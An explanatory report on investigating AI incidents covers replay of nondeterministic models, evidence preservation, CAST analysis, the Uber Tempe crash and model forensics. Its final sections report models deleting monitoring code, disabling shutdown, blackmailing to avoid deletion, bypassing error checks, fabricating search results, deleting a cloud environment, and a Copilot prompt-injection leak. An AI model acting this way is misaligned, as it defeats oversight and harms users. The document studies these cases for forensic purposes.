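Repeating the arithmetic exactly is the hardest condition to meet. Computers round their results, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A server that handles many customers groups their requests into batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes the random draw, so the software always takes the most probable token. But if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can still change which one it picks.

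*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names batching as the most common source of this noise. It also reports thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service, in which the outputs differed at only a small number of positions. Even a single difference, however, can redirect a long task. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's accuracy on the same test moved by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes earlier research that found more variation in longer outputs, so an agent that reasons at length will be among the hardest to reproduce.

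The agent's surroundings change too. A web page it read on Monday may be different by Thursday, and reusing the seed doesn't prevent that. Hydari and Iqbal recommend giving the agent its tools' recorded answers instead of letting it query the tools again. This works until the agent does something it didn't do the first time, for which there is no recorded answer. From then on, investigators need a simulated environment that can respond to new actions.

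Replay is easier at the waterworks, since its dose model probably makes no random draws and runs on one machine. If the old readings don't reproduce the old dose, to within rounding, something is missing from the copy. The replay should begin well before the overdose, so that the filter has the right history. But the recorded readings came from water treated with the original doses, so once a modified controller gives a different dose, the later readings no longer describe the water it would have produced.

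If a system's behavior varies between replays, investigators should replay it many times and count how often the failure recurs. If the agent deletes the files in 30 of 100 replays, the deletion was not a fluke. If the count drops to 2 in 100 after investigators change one component, they have evidence that the change made deletion less likely, which a single run before and after the change could not have provided.

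A count of zero in 100 replays does not rule out an action that occurs in 1 per cent of runs, because such an action has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of never appearing. It takes about 300 replays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. For a serious failure, 300 replays are usually worth the computing cost, but they require a copy of the controller that can still be run. The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face break-in could not make such a count for the main model involved because they could not query it.

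### The wreckage rule and Article 73

The US federal regulation *§ 830.10 Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* (eCFR) requires an aircraft operator to preserve the wreckage, the flight and voice recorders and the maintenance records, as far as possible, after any accident or incident it must report. This duty lasts until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Nobody may move the wreckage except to free people who are injured or trapped, to protect the public, or to save the wreckage from further damage. Anyone who moves it should, if possible, first sketch and photograph where it lay. The operator must also keep its internal memos about the event until the NTSB says otherwise.

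The exceptions also suit AI controllers. Disconnecting the pump protects the public, copying the memory protects the evidence from damage, and a note of what changed serves the same purpose as the photographs. Software is easier to preserve than a wrecked aircraft because it can be copied, and an exact copy of a controller is as good as the original.

The closest European rule, Article 73 of the AI Act, is weaker. Under the European Commission's published text, the provider must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the evidence, but it doesn't need their permission. The rule binds the provider, not the organisation using the system, so it wouldn't stop the waterworks from wiping its own sensor logs.

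The ban on altering the system applies to the investigation that follows the report, which leaves another gap. The reporting deadlines of two to 15 days are outer limits, and under the general rule the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Read literally, though, the ban does not cover an engineer who rewrites the filter on day three and reports on day ten. Nor does it clearly cover a repair that nobody calls an investigation. The Commission's draft guidance seems to cover repairs more broadly, since the law firm Latham & Watkins summarises it as a prohibition on altering the system during the investigation without telling the authorities. A careful provider can avoid the problem by sending an incomplete first report on the first day, which the article allows, and leaving the system alone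 until then.

None of this binds anyone in practice yet. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules on which systems count as high-risk and what their providers must do. It did not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, and the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026, has passed, but no system has high-risk status until the classification rules start. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, likewise says that the reporting duty starts with the postponed rules, on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices.

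A system already on the market when the Act's rules start will be exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A waterworks that installs its controller in 2027 could therefore operate it for years without this duty. Four overdoses that made nobody ill would also probably not count as a serious incident, so the waterworks should write its own preservation rule into the contract with the developer before the trial begins.

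### Reasons to keep less

Privacy is the strongest reason for keeping less. The waterworks' logs contain little about anyone except the operators, but a coding agent's logs may include its customers' passwords, and an office assistant's may include their medical letters. In May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had chosen to delete. OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new logs ended that September. An order limited to one agent's logs for one week would have been much easier to defend.

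Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, refers to a minimum of six months for logs. Even that is short, because a safety board can take two years to name a cause. Keeping everyone's data for longer would be hard to justify, so the most important step is for someone to suspend routine deletion as soon as an incident comes to light.

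Theft of the weights is a serious concern for a few models. If a model can break into computers, a thief who copies its weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards, and each extra copy is another place to steal it from. This risk is a good reason not to send such weights to a regulator's office, but the developer has little reason to delete them, because it can keep them and let investigators run the model on its premises, as Ezell and colleagues propose.

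Storing the model itself costs little. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which costs around $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. One saved checkpoint can be used to investigate every incident that involved that version, so even a company with thousands of incidents needs to save only a handful of models. Some laboratories have promised to keep the weights of retired models. Logs and training data can take far more space, and keeping old software in working order takes engineers' time.

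Companies are less open about legal exposure. An injured person's lawyer may later demand anything they keep, and Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability discourages organisations from documenting incidents. In the United States, however, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must already preserve relevant records, and courts can penalise it for losing them, so deleting the model after an overdose could add to its legal trouble. Insurers could give companies another reason to keep evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims.

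### Sealed custody

Most of these objections are to people seeing or using the evidence rather than to its existence. Sealed custody means keeping the failed system complete and runnable but locked, so that nobody can open it alone or alter it unnoticed.

The seal depends on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight changes the code. On the first day, the developer calculates hashes for the weights, the software and the logs and gives them to someone independent, such as the regulator or the waterworks' insurer. The regulator can then check later that the weights are unchanged without keeping a copy of them. If only the developer holds the hashes, it can replace a file and its hash together, and comparing them won't reveal the change.

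The developer then encrypts the sealed copy and splits the key with the oversight body, so that neither can open it alone. Investigators work on a duplicate, using a machine with no outside connection, and a log records who opened it and what they ran. FindLaw's *§ 49.831.12 Access to and release of wreckage, records, mail, and cargo* again offers a model from aviation. Only people authorised by the NTSB's investigator in charge may have access to the wreckage, and whoever receives it afterwards must sign for it.

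Personal data needs an additional step. *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes a system that records an agent's run, seals the record, and lets someone remove secrets from the shared version if they sign a statement that they did so. An auditor can then read the record without seeing passwords, for example. The paper found no existing product that combined tamper-proof sealing, replay and this kind of redaction, but this is the judgement of people who built a competing system.

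A seal shows that a file hasn't changed since the first day, but not that this file was running the pump on the night of the overdose. Investigators can establish that only if the controller recorded the hash of its own weights and settings each time it started, on a machine the developer can't edit. The works has to arrange this before the trial, and it costs almost nothing.

The oversight body should end custody by a written decision, on a date it sets at the start and can extend. Until then, the developer may repair a separate copy and offer it to the works, so preserving the failed controller doesn't have to delay its replacement.

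## What should the investigation establish?

The waterworks controller may have failed without any part breaking, but investigators who have the failed controller and its logs tend to begin by asking which part broke.

Suppose the works switches its intake from the muddy river to a clean reservoir. Clean water uses up less chlorine, so the amount left free in the water jumps within minutes. As specified, the filter discards any sudden jump for ten minutes, because most come from a faulty sensor, so it keeps passing on the old, low reading. The model responds with a high dose, which would be right if the reading were true. The fixed limit, set for the dirtiest water, allows that dose. The alarm reaches the operator behind eleven others, and the operator deals with them in order, as the shift instructions require.

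Every component has worked as its designers specified, but the water still has too much chlorine in it. An investigator who insists on finding a broken part will probably blame the operator, because a person can always be said to have acted too slowly. The waterworks will then retrain the operator, but the next change of intake will still cause a fifth overdose.

Software agents can fail in much the same way. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) points out that users authorise a task and safeguards check individual operations, but the harm appears only in the outcome. A user might approve 47 reasonable steps without seeing their combined effect. In one of Huang's cases, an AI coding tool at Amazon deleted and recreated a cloud environment to solve a problem, causing a 13-hour outage. Engineers had authorised the tool to help with code, but nobody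 had authorised it to decide when to delete a working environment.

### Leveson's method, step by step

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built the accident model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) around this problem and describes it in full in *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012). In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024), she argues that engineers should spend less effort on making each component reliable and more on enforcing safe behaviour by the whole system.

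STAMP treats safety as a matter of control. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must always meet, such as "the water leaving the works never contains more than a safe amount of chlorine". People, devices and organisations enforce it. Leveson calls them all controllers, but "enforcers" avoids confusion with AI controllers here. Each enforcer needs a way to act, feedback about the result, and a picture of the current state of whatever it controls, which may be a person's belief or an estimate stored in software. Enforcement can fail because an enforcer doesn't act, takes a harmful action, acts too early or too late, or stops too soon. Often the action would have been sensible if the picture had been correct, as with the chlorine model.

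CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the method for applying STAMP to an accident that has already happened. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* demonstrates it with Comair pilot Paul Nelson's analysis of the crash of Comair flight 5191 at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the crew took off from the wrong runway, which was too short for the aircraft, and 49 of the 50 people on board died.

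The analyst first names the hazard, which in this case is an aircraft operating on the wrong runway. A hazard should describe the state of the whole system, as MIT OpenCourseWare advises students, and not the behaviour of one component such as the software or the pilots. For the waterworks, the hazard is "too much chlorine in the water" rather than "the filter drops good readings", which blames one component before the investigation has started.

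In the second step, the analyst restates the hazard as the constraint that should have prevented it, in this case that the people and procedures around the airport must keep aircraft off the wrong runway. In the third step, the analyst identifies who or what was supposed to enforce that constraint. The analyst starts with the physical events, moves to whoever was directly in control, and adds others only if they are needed to explain a failure already listed. Nelson's analysis begins with the crew and goes on to the airline, the airport, the control tower, the chart publisher and several offices of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

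In the fourth and longest step, the analyst records each enforcer's safety duties, what it did or failed to do, what it wrongly believed, and the circumstances. The Comair crew, for example, taxied to runway 26 instead of 22 and didn't compare their compass heading with the runway's. They believed they were on 22 and their chart showed the route correctly. They also expected no runway lights, because they thought many lights at the airport were out. It was dark, they were short of sleep, and construction work had changed the route. Comair had no set procedure for checking the heading.

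Each answer raises a question about somebody else. The airport had faxed Comair a notice about the changes, but the airline's internal process left it out of the crew's papers. The air traffic controller cleared the flight for take-off while it was waiting at the wrong runway. He was tired too, and was doing the tower and radar jobs alone. The FAA wanted two people for those jobs but had said so only verbally, and the local overtime budget was too small to pay for a second person.

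In 2007 the NTSB found that the main cause was the crew's failure to use the available cues. Nelson's analysis is consistent with that finding, but it is more useful for preventing the mistake because it explains why another competent crew could have made it too.

CAST doesn't tell the analyst when to stop. Comair was in bankruptcy and wanted wage cuts, the pilots talked about such things while taxiing, and the analysis counts the bankruptcy as part of the context. An analyst could go on to ask why the airline was bankrupt. A sensible place to stop is the highest level at which someone could have prevented the accident and can still prevent the next one. It is also hard to know how much CAST would find in a new case, because demonstrations like this one revisit accidents that official investigators have already documented.

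### Three kinds of cause in an AI agent

CAST gives little guidance on what to look for inside a language model. Ezell and colleagues provide some by sorting the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are the agent's training data, its training method, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, all of which stay the same wherever people use the agent. An investigator who suspects one of these should read the list of recent changes and find out whether other users of the same version had the same trouble. Several changes may have caused the failure together. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter users, the company concluded that a combination of changes might have caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone.

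Contextual factors are specific to the occasion of the failure. The user's request may have been ambiguous, a tool may have been unavailable, or a web page may have contained hidden instructions. The agent may also have had more access than the task required. The investigator reconstructs the inputs, tools and access the agent had at the time and compares them with those on occasions when it did the same job well.

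Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes closest to the harm. The framework divides them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, and an investigator reads the transcript to find which occurred first. Suppose a coding agent is adding card payments to a website. It may overlook existing code (observation), fail to understand that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly (understanding), write its own insecure card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (execution). Ezell and colleagues use these labels for patterns in behaviour, without claiming that the agent has a human-like mind. They also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions, so investigators can use a transcript to form an explanation but not to confirm it.

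The labels matter because they lead to different repairs. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. The scaffolding's failure to filter the email was a system factor, and the email itself was a contextual factor. The cognitive error is still unclear. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. Better marking of outside text would help in the first case but do little in the second. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public record doesn't contain the logs needed to determine which error occurred.

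The three categories of cause centre on the agent and have no separate place for the manager who cut the staff or the regulator who approved the test. An investigator can therefore use CAST for the whole system, and the three categories when the analysis reaches the AI component.

### Tempe, Arizona, 18 March 2018

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how much investigators can miss if they look for only one faulty component. Uber was testing modified Volvo SUVs as self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe. One evening, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

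The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The car's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It classified each object, for example as a vehicle or bicycle, and predicted its path from the usual goal of objects in that class and the object's previous positions.

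| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the next lane |
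| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; no room left to steer round; braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds; gradual slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel |

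The car detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact and tracked her until it hit her. But each time the software reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It repeatedly treated her as a stationary object that had just appeared, although she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor failures or software faults during the trip.

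Uber had built in the one-second braking delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the second began. If the danger remained afterwards, the software braked hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

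Removing the delay alone would almost certainly not have prevented the collision. Uber also limited how hard the software could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how fast the braking could build up (5 metres per second cubed). The car therefore needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact. By rough arithmetic, immediate braking would have slowed the car by about 10 mph, compared with the 4 mph it actually lost, and that might have saved Herzberg's life. To avoid hitting her, the software would have had to predict her path sooner.

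The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so its system might have done worse in reality. But the two systems could have run together. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, engineers had changed the frequency of Uber's radar and set priorities for braking, and Volvo's system stayed on.

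### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had put it at the bottom of the centre console, and she was looking down towards that spot for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds.

An attentive person would probably have had time to act. On a later night, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away, a distance the car would cover in nearly ten seconds at the speed of the crash. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there, so the test overstates how well a driver would normally see. Even so, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could likely have avoided Herzberg or reduced the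 force of the impact.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person, with a simplified tablet, so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise still used two people. Uber's lone operator had driven this route 73 times in self-driving mode. People who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching closely, which safety researchers call automation complacency. A second person in the car might have noticed if the operator stopped paying attention.

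The company also had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the footage. In the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash.

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Information about risk within the company did not reach the people who needed it. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. Yet the software did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among the possible goals it considered for a pedestrian. Somebody responsible for safety across the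 whole division could have noticed this mismatch between the training and the software.

The state of Arizona oversaw the testing less directly. It did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars with a person inside, so no official had asked Uber how it would keep its operators attentive.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

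All six recommendations are for organisations. The federal car safety regulator should require a safety report from anyone testing such cars on public roads, and evaluate the reports. Arizona should require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before issuing a permit. The national association of motor vehicle administrators should tell other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same. Uber should finish setting up a formal system for managing safety. It expected this to take four to five years, but sold the division at the end of 2020, before that time was up.

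The headline cause names one operator, but none of the remedies concerns her. The remedies are the better guide to what the investigation found. Dismissing her would have put another operator alone in the same seat, and the 18 earlier violations suggest that some replacements would have looked at their phones too.

A search for a faulty component could also have stopped at the software. In the terms used by Ezell and colleagues, the software's observation was adequate but its understanding failed. That finding is precise and useful, and Uber could then have changed the software to account for people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber did make that repair, which was necessary, but the repair alone would have left the cars without backup braking or close supervision the next time something unfamiliar appeared. The search would also probably have missed the decision to switch off Volvo's braking,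 because that system was deliberately disabled, not broken. A car's data doesn't show the cut from two operators to one or the lack of a safety department.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

The criminal cases went differently from the recommendations. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

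The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, blaming the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the control-room operators. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light on their panel showed only that the command to close it had been sent.

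Tempe fits the idea only in part. The operator had broken a clear rule, and looking up would probably have prevented the collision. But the company relied on her as its main protection in an emergency, gave her no warning until a fifth of a second before the impact, and had good reason to expect that operators would look away. A report that includes only the operator's failings or only the company's is misleading.

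The idea can also be taken too far and become a general excuse. Investigators should establish what the person could realistically have done with the information, time and means available. At the waterworks, they could replay the night's screens and alarms to five other operators who don't know what happened. If four of them also reach the chlorine alarm late, the alarm system needs to change, but if all five catch it at once, investigators should look more closely at the operator's conduct. This is better than relying on an investigator's judgement, because the right alarm will seem obvious to anyone who knows how the night ended.

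MIT OpenCourseWare recommends starting from the assumption that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, and asking why each action made sense at the time. This assumption is useful, but investigators should test it against the evidence. Some people cut corners, and an analysis that explains everyone's conduct by their circumstances will eventually excuse the managers as well as the operator.

### Blame that falls on the machine

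The opposite mistake is to blame the machine for a decision that managers made. When the NTSB released its documents on the Tempe crash, KPBS (2019) reported that the car had not recognised Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian and that its braking was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Both statements describe the machine, and the second leaves out who designed the braking that way and why. Uber's engineers chose to delay braking to avoid false alarms, and its managers decided that one operator was a good enough backup.

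The same thing could happen at the waterworks. "The AI overdosed the water" is accurate, but it leaves out that the manager wanted a high limit so that the trial would be interrupted less often. The developer and the works may both accept that account, since the model can't dispute it.

After the outage, Amazon said publicly that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. That explanation may be correct but incomplete. According to Huang, Amazon had set its engineers a target for using the AI tool only weeks before. A full investigation would ask who set the target, who decided what access the tool should have, and whether anybody considered the target and the access together.

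Business leaders disagree about who should answer for such mistakes. In 2026 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School surveyed more than 1,000 of them about serious errors by AI systems, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* Roughly a quarter held the person who used the tool responsible, another quarter chose that person's manager, and another quarter chose the firm's risk team. About one in ten chose the vendor, and a similar proportion didn't know.

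The survey measures opinions about responsibility in general, so it can't show who caused any particular failure. But about half of the answers were the person using the tool or that person's immediate boss, and none of those reported was the executive who decided to deploy it. If a company hasn't decided in advance who is responsible, the people with the least power to argue may well be blamed. The waterworks should therefore write down before the trial who is responsible for the limit, the alarms and the staffing.

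Entrepreneur also describes a large US retailer where an employee made a mistake in the instructions for an AI email tool, which then sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. The account comes from a vice president of Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, so its emphasis on the employee's mistake is unsurprising. An investigator would also want to know why one person's instructions could reach so many customers without a second check, and why nobody noticed for hours.

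### Findings the report should contain

The waterworks' report doesn't need to be long, but it should contain the following:

1. A timeline from the logs, with the evidence for each entry and any gaps marked.
2. The hazard and the violated constraint, in a sentence each, without naming a culprit.
3. For every component, whether it met its specification, and whether the specification was right for the conditions that night.
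4. How the components affected each other, including any safeguard that someone had switched off, and why.
5. What the operator could see, how much time there was, and how other operators did with the same information.
6. Who chose the limit, the alarms, the staffing and the length of the trial, what they knew, and what they were trying to achieve.
7. Earlier warnings, such as the first three overdoses, and how far up the organisation each one got.
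8. For each proposed remedy, whether it would have prevented the overdose, how the investigators know, and who ran the test.
9. What remains unexplained, and which explanations the evidence can't yet separate.

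## How can investigators tell why a learned model acted as it did?

Suppose the investigators at the waterworks replay the second overdose and find that the readings were good and the filter passed them on correctly, but the dose model still ordered far too much chlorine. The investigators now know which component produced the bad dose, but they can't look up the reason, because nobody wrote a rule for it. The model's behaviour comes from a large set of weights, and reading them one at a time doesn't explain it.

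Software agents are even harder to investigate. An agent usually writes out its reasoning as it works, so investigators have an explanation from the start, but it may be wrong. The agent may also behave differently when they rerun it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite work that treats the randomness in an agent's decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what happened.

### One action, several causes

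*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post by researchers who study such cases, opens with a hypothetical example in which an AI company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. At least four causes could produce this behavior.

| Cause | Why the agent deleted the code | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | It took the code for leftovers that slowed the program down | A filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them |
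| A badly set task | Its instructions were to remove everything slow, with no exceptions | Better instructions |
| A habit rewarded in training | Training rewarded fast programs, and deleting checks made programs faster | Different training |
| Deliberate subversion | It identified the code as oversight and acted to escape it | Tight restrictions on the model, or withdrawal |

A filter is cheap and should stop a confused agent. It won't stop one that is trying to escape oversight, because that agent will look for a way round it. The company therefore has to know the cause before choosing a remedy, and it could mistake either cause for the other.

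The post calls a bad action a "mistake" if the AI system caused harm without realising it, and "misalignment" if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. A habit learned in training can be either. An agent may delete checks because nothing in its training marked them as important, or it may note in its reasoning that the user would object and delete them anyway. Both cases call for a change in training, but only the second suggests that the agent will ignore the user's wishes elsewhere.

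The researchers also built two cases in which an agent appears to send money to the same wrong address. In the first, the agent has to repay a friend but also has instructions to send money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. In the second, the agent repays the friend, and the researchers then change the address throughout its record so that it seems to have paid the wrong person in good faith. A good forensic report should incriminate only the agent with the extra instructions.

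### Alarming behaviour with ordinary explanations

The post lists ten cases in which a model's behaviour looked sinister but had a more ordinary cause. In one, Anthropic put defamatory articles about itself in the search results given to its model Claude Opus 4.5. The model made up different results, which looked like lying to protect its maker. Closer examination showed that it was treating the articles as an attacker's attempt to plant instructions, which it had been trained to ignore.

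In another case, models working through maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models' instruction to finish the problems conflicted with their instruction to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction came first, the models stopped disabling the mechanism.

Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmail a person to avoid deletion. The prompt told the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail from 86 to 18 per cent. That instruction explains most of the blackmail, but 18 per cent is still a high rate for a model that wasn't given it.

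The researchers say they chose the post's ten cases to persuade readers that a bad action doesn't prove a bad motive, so the list can't show how often alarming behaviour has an ordinary cause. Some of the explanations are also not very reassuring. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model took overly aggressive actions because its drive to complete the user's task outweighed the risks. That isn't subversion, but a chlorine controller with the same trait would be dangerous.

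### How researchers test an explanation

Model forensics means finding out why a model took a bad action, whether the findings clear the model or incriminate it. The methods come from a 2026 paper, *Model Incrimination*, which sets up six environments in which models behave badly and investigates each in two steps. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning to collect possible explanations, then change the environment to test them. Nobody can check an explanation against the model's true motive, so the researchers accept one only when several independent experiments support it.

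The post treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. This definition is modest because a model may have nothing like a person's consistent aims. For example, one part of the model may drive an action while another part represents the action as bad.

Investigators read the model's reasoning first because they can't test an explanation that nobody has thought of. Few people would have guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 was responding to a supposed attack. If future models reason in a form that people can't read, investigators will lose their main source of possible explanations, even if they can still ask yes-or-no questions about the model's behaviour.

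The paper's best worked example, which the post summarises, concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers told it to add an automatic error check to a software library and then save a small file. The library was already full of errors, so the new check blocked the file. The model could either fix every error or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13 per cent of runs. Its reasoning contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

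That suggested a preference for less effort, which the researchers tested in two ways. If effort was the reason, the model should bypass the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as they removed errors. If the model had instead misunderstood the task, it should sometimes say, when asked about the situation as an outsider, that the errors ought to stay. It never did, so the shortcut was not a misunderstanding.

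The researchers found it harder to establish whether the model knew that the user would object. They let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that was hiding something should choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work, but this model didn't. They concluded that the preference for less effort was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They were not confident in the second conclusion, because the model might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been unwilling to cover up an action it still knew was wrong.

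### Why a model's own reasons can mislead

*Why did my model do that*, an earlier study by Aditya and Gerson, shows how much a model's stated reasons can differ from the circumstances that change its behaviour. They asked Kimi K2.5, a related model, to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. A legal review among the company's documents revealed that its main client used the product to watch and target an ethnic minority. In 65 per cent of runs, the model added a warning to the investors.

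When the researchers then replaced the documents with a bland legal review, the rate fell to zero, so the surveillance had set off the warnings. Removing only the ethical content lowered the rate to 35 per cent, a drop about three times as large as that from any other single change. No single removal brought it close to zero, but removing several factors together lowered it to about 3 per cent.

They also kept the content the same and changed the recipient. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88 per cent of runs when writing to the company's board, 29 per cent to a reporter, 23 per cent to a regulator and 11 per cent to landlords. A tendency to expose wrongdoing would, on its own, suggest higher rates for the reporter and the regulator. The recipient's financial stake also seems to have affected whether the model disclosed the surveillance.

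The model's justifications contained many reasons at once, and the most frequent reason did not have the largest effect. An investigator who only counted the reasons in the transcripts would have ranked their effects wrongly.

Investigators need more runs to detect smaller effects. With 100 runs of each version of a test, chance alone typically shifts the gap between two rates like these by five to seven percentage points. A fall from 65 to 35 per cent is far outside that range. But when Aditya and Gerson moved the company from Myanmar to Sweden, with several other factors already removed, the rate fell only from 18 to 13 per cent. An investigator would need about 800 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

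Aditya and Gerson warn that it can be unclear what a change has altered. For example, deleting the ethical content from a legal review may also make the document shorter and less alarming in general.

Investigators can also use replay to test whether a single sentence in a transcript affected what the model did. They keep the transcript up to that sentence, remove or replace the sentence, and let the model continue many times. If the bad action becomes rarer, the sentence probably mattered. According to the *If we had a misalignment warning shot* post, Macar and colleagues studied blackmail this way and found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often the model resorted to it, even though a reader would have taken them as the motive.

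### Looking for the cause in training

All these tests examine the finished model. To find out where a habit came from, investigators have to go back to its training.

At the waterworks, investigators could search the training records for days like the one with the overdose. They might find that in three past springs the operators raised the dose for a week while flushing the pipes, and that the water was cold and clear then, as it was during the overdose. The model may have learned that cold, clear water calls for a high dose. To check, an engineer can run an ablation test on the training data by removing those three weeks, retraining the model and replaying the conditions of the overdose. Training involves chance, so the engineer should retrain several times with the three weeks and several times without them. Retraining a small dose model takes little computing time.

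Retraining a large language model from the beginning costs far too much for most investigations. The developer can instead test checkpoints saved during training to find the first one that shows the behaviour, then study what the model learned between that checkpoint and the one before it. Repeating only that stage of training, without the suspect material, may be affordable. Outside investigators need the checkpoints and training records to do any of this, and laboratories are especially reluctant to share them.

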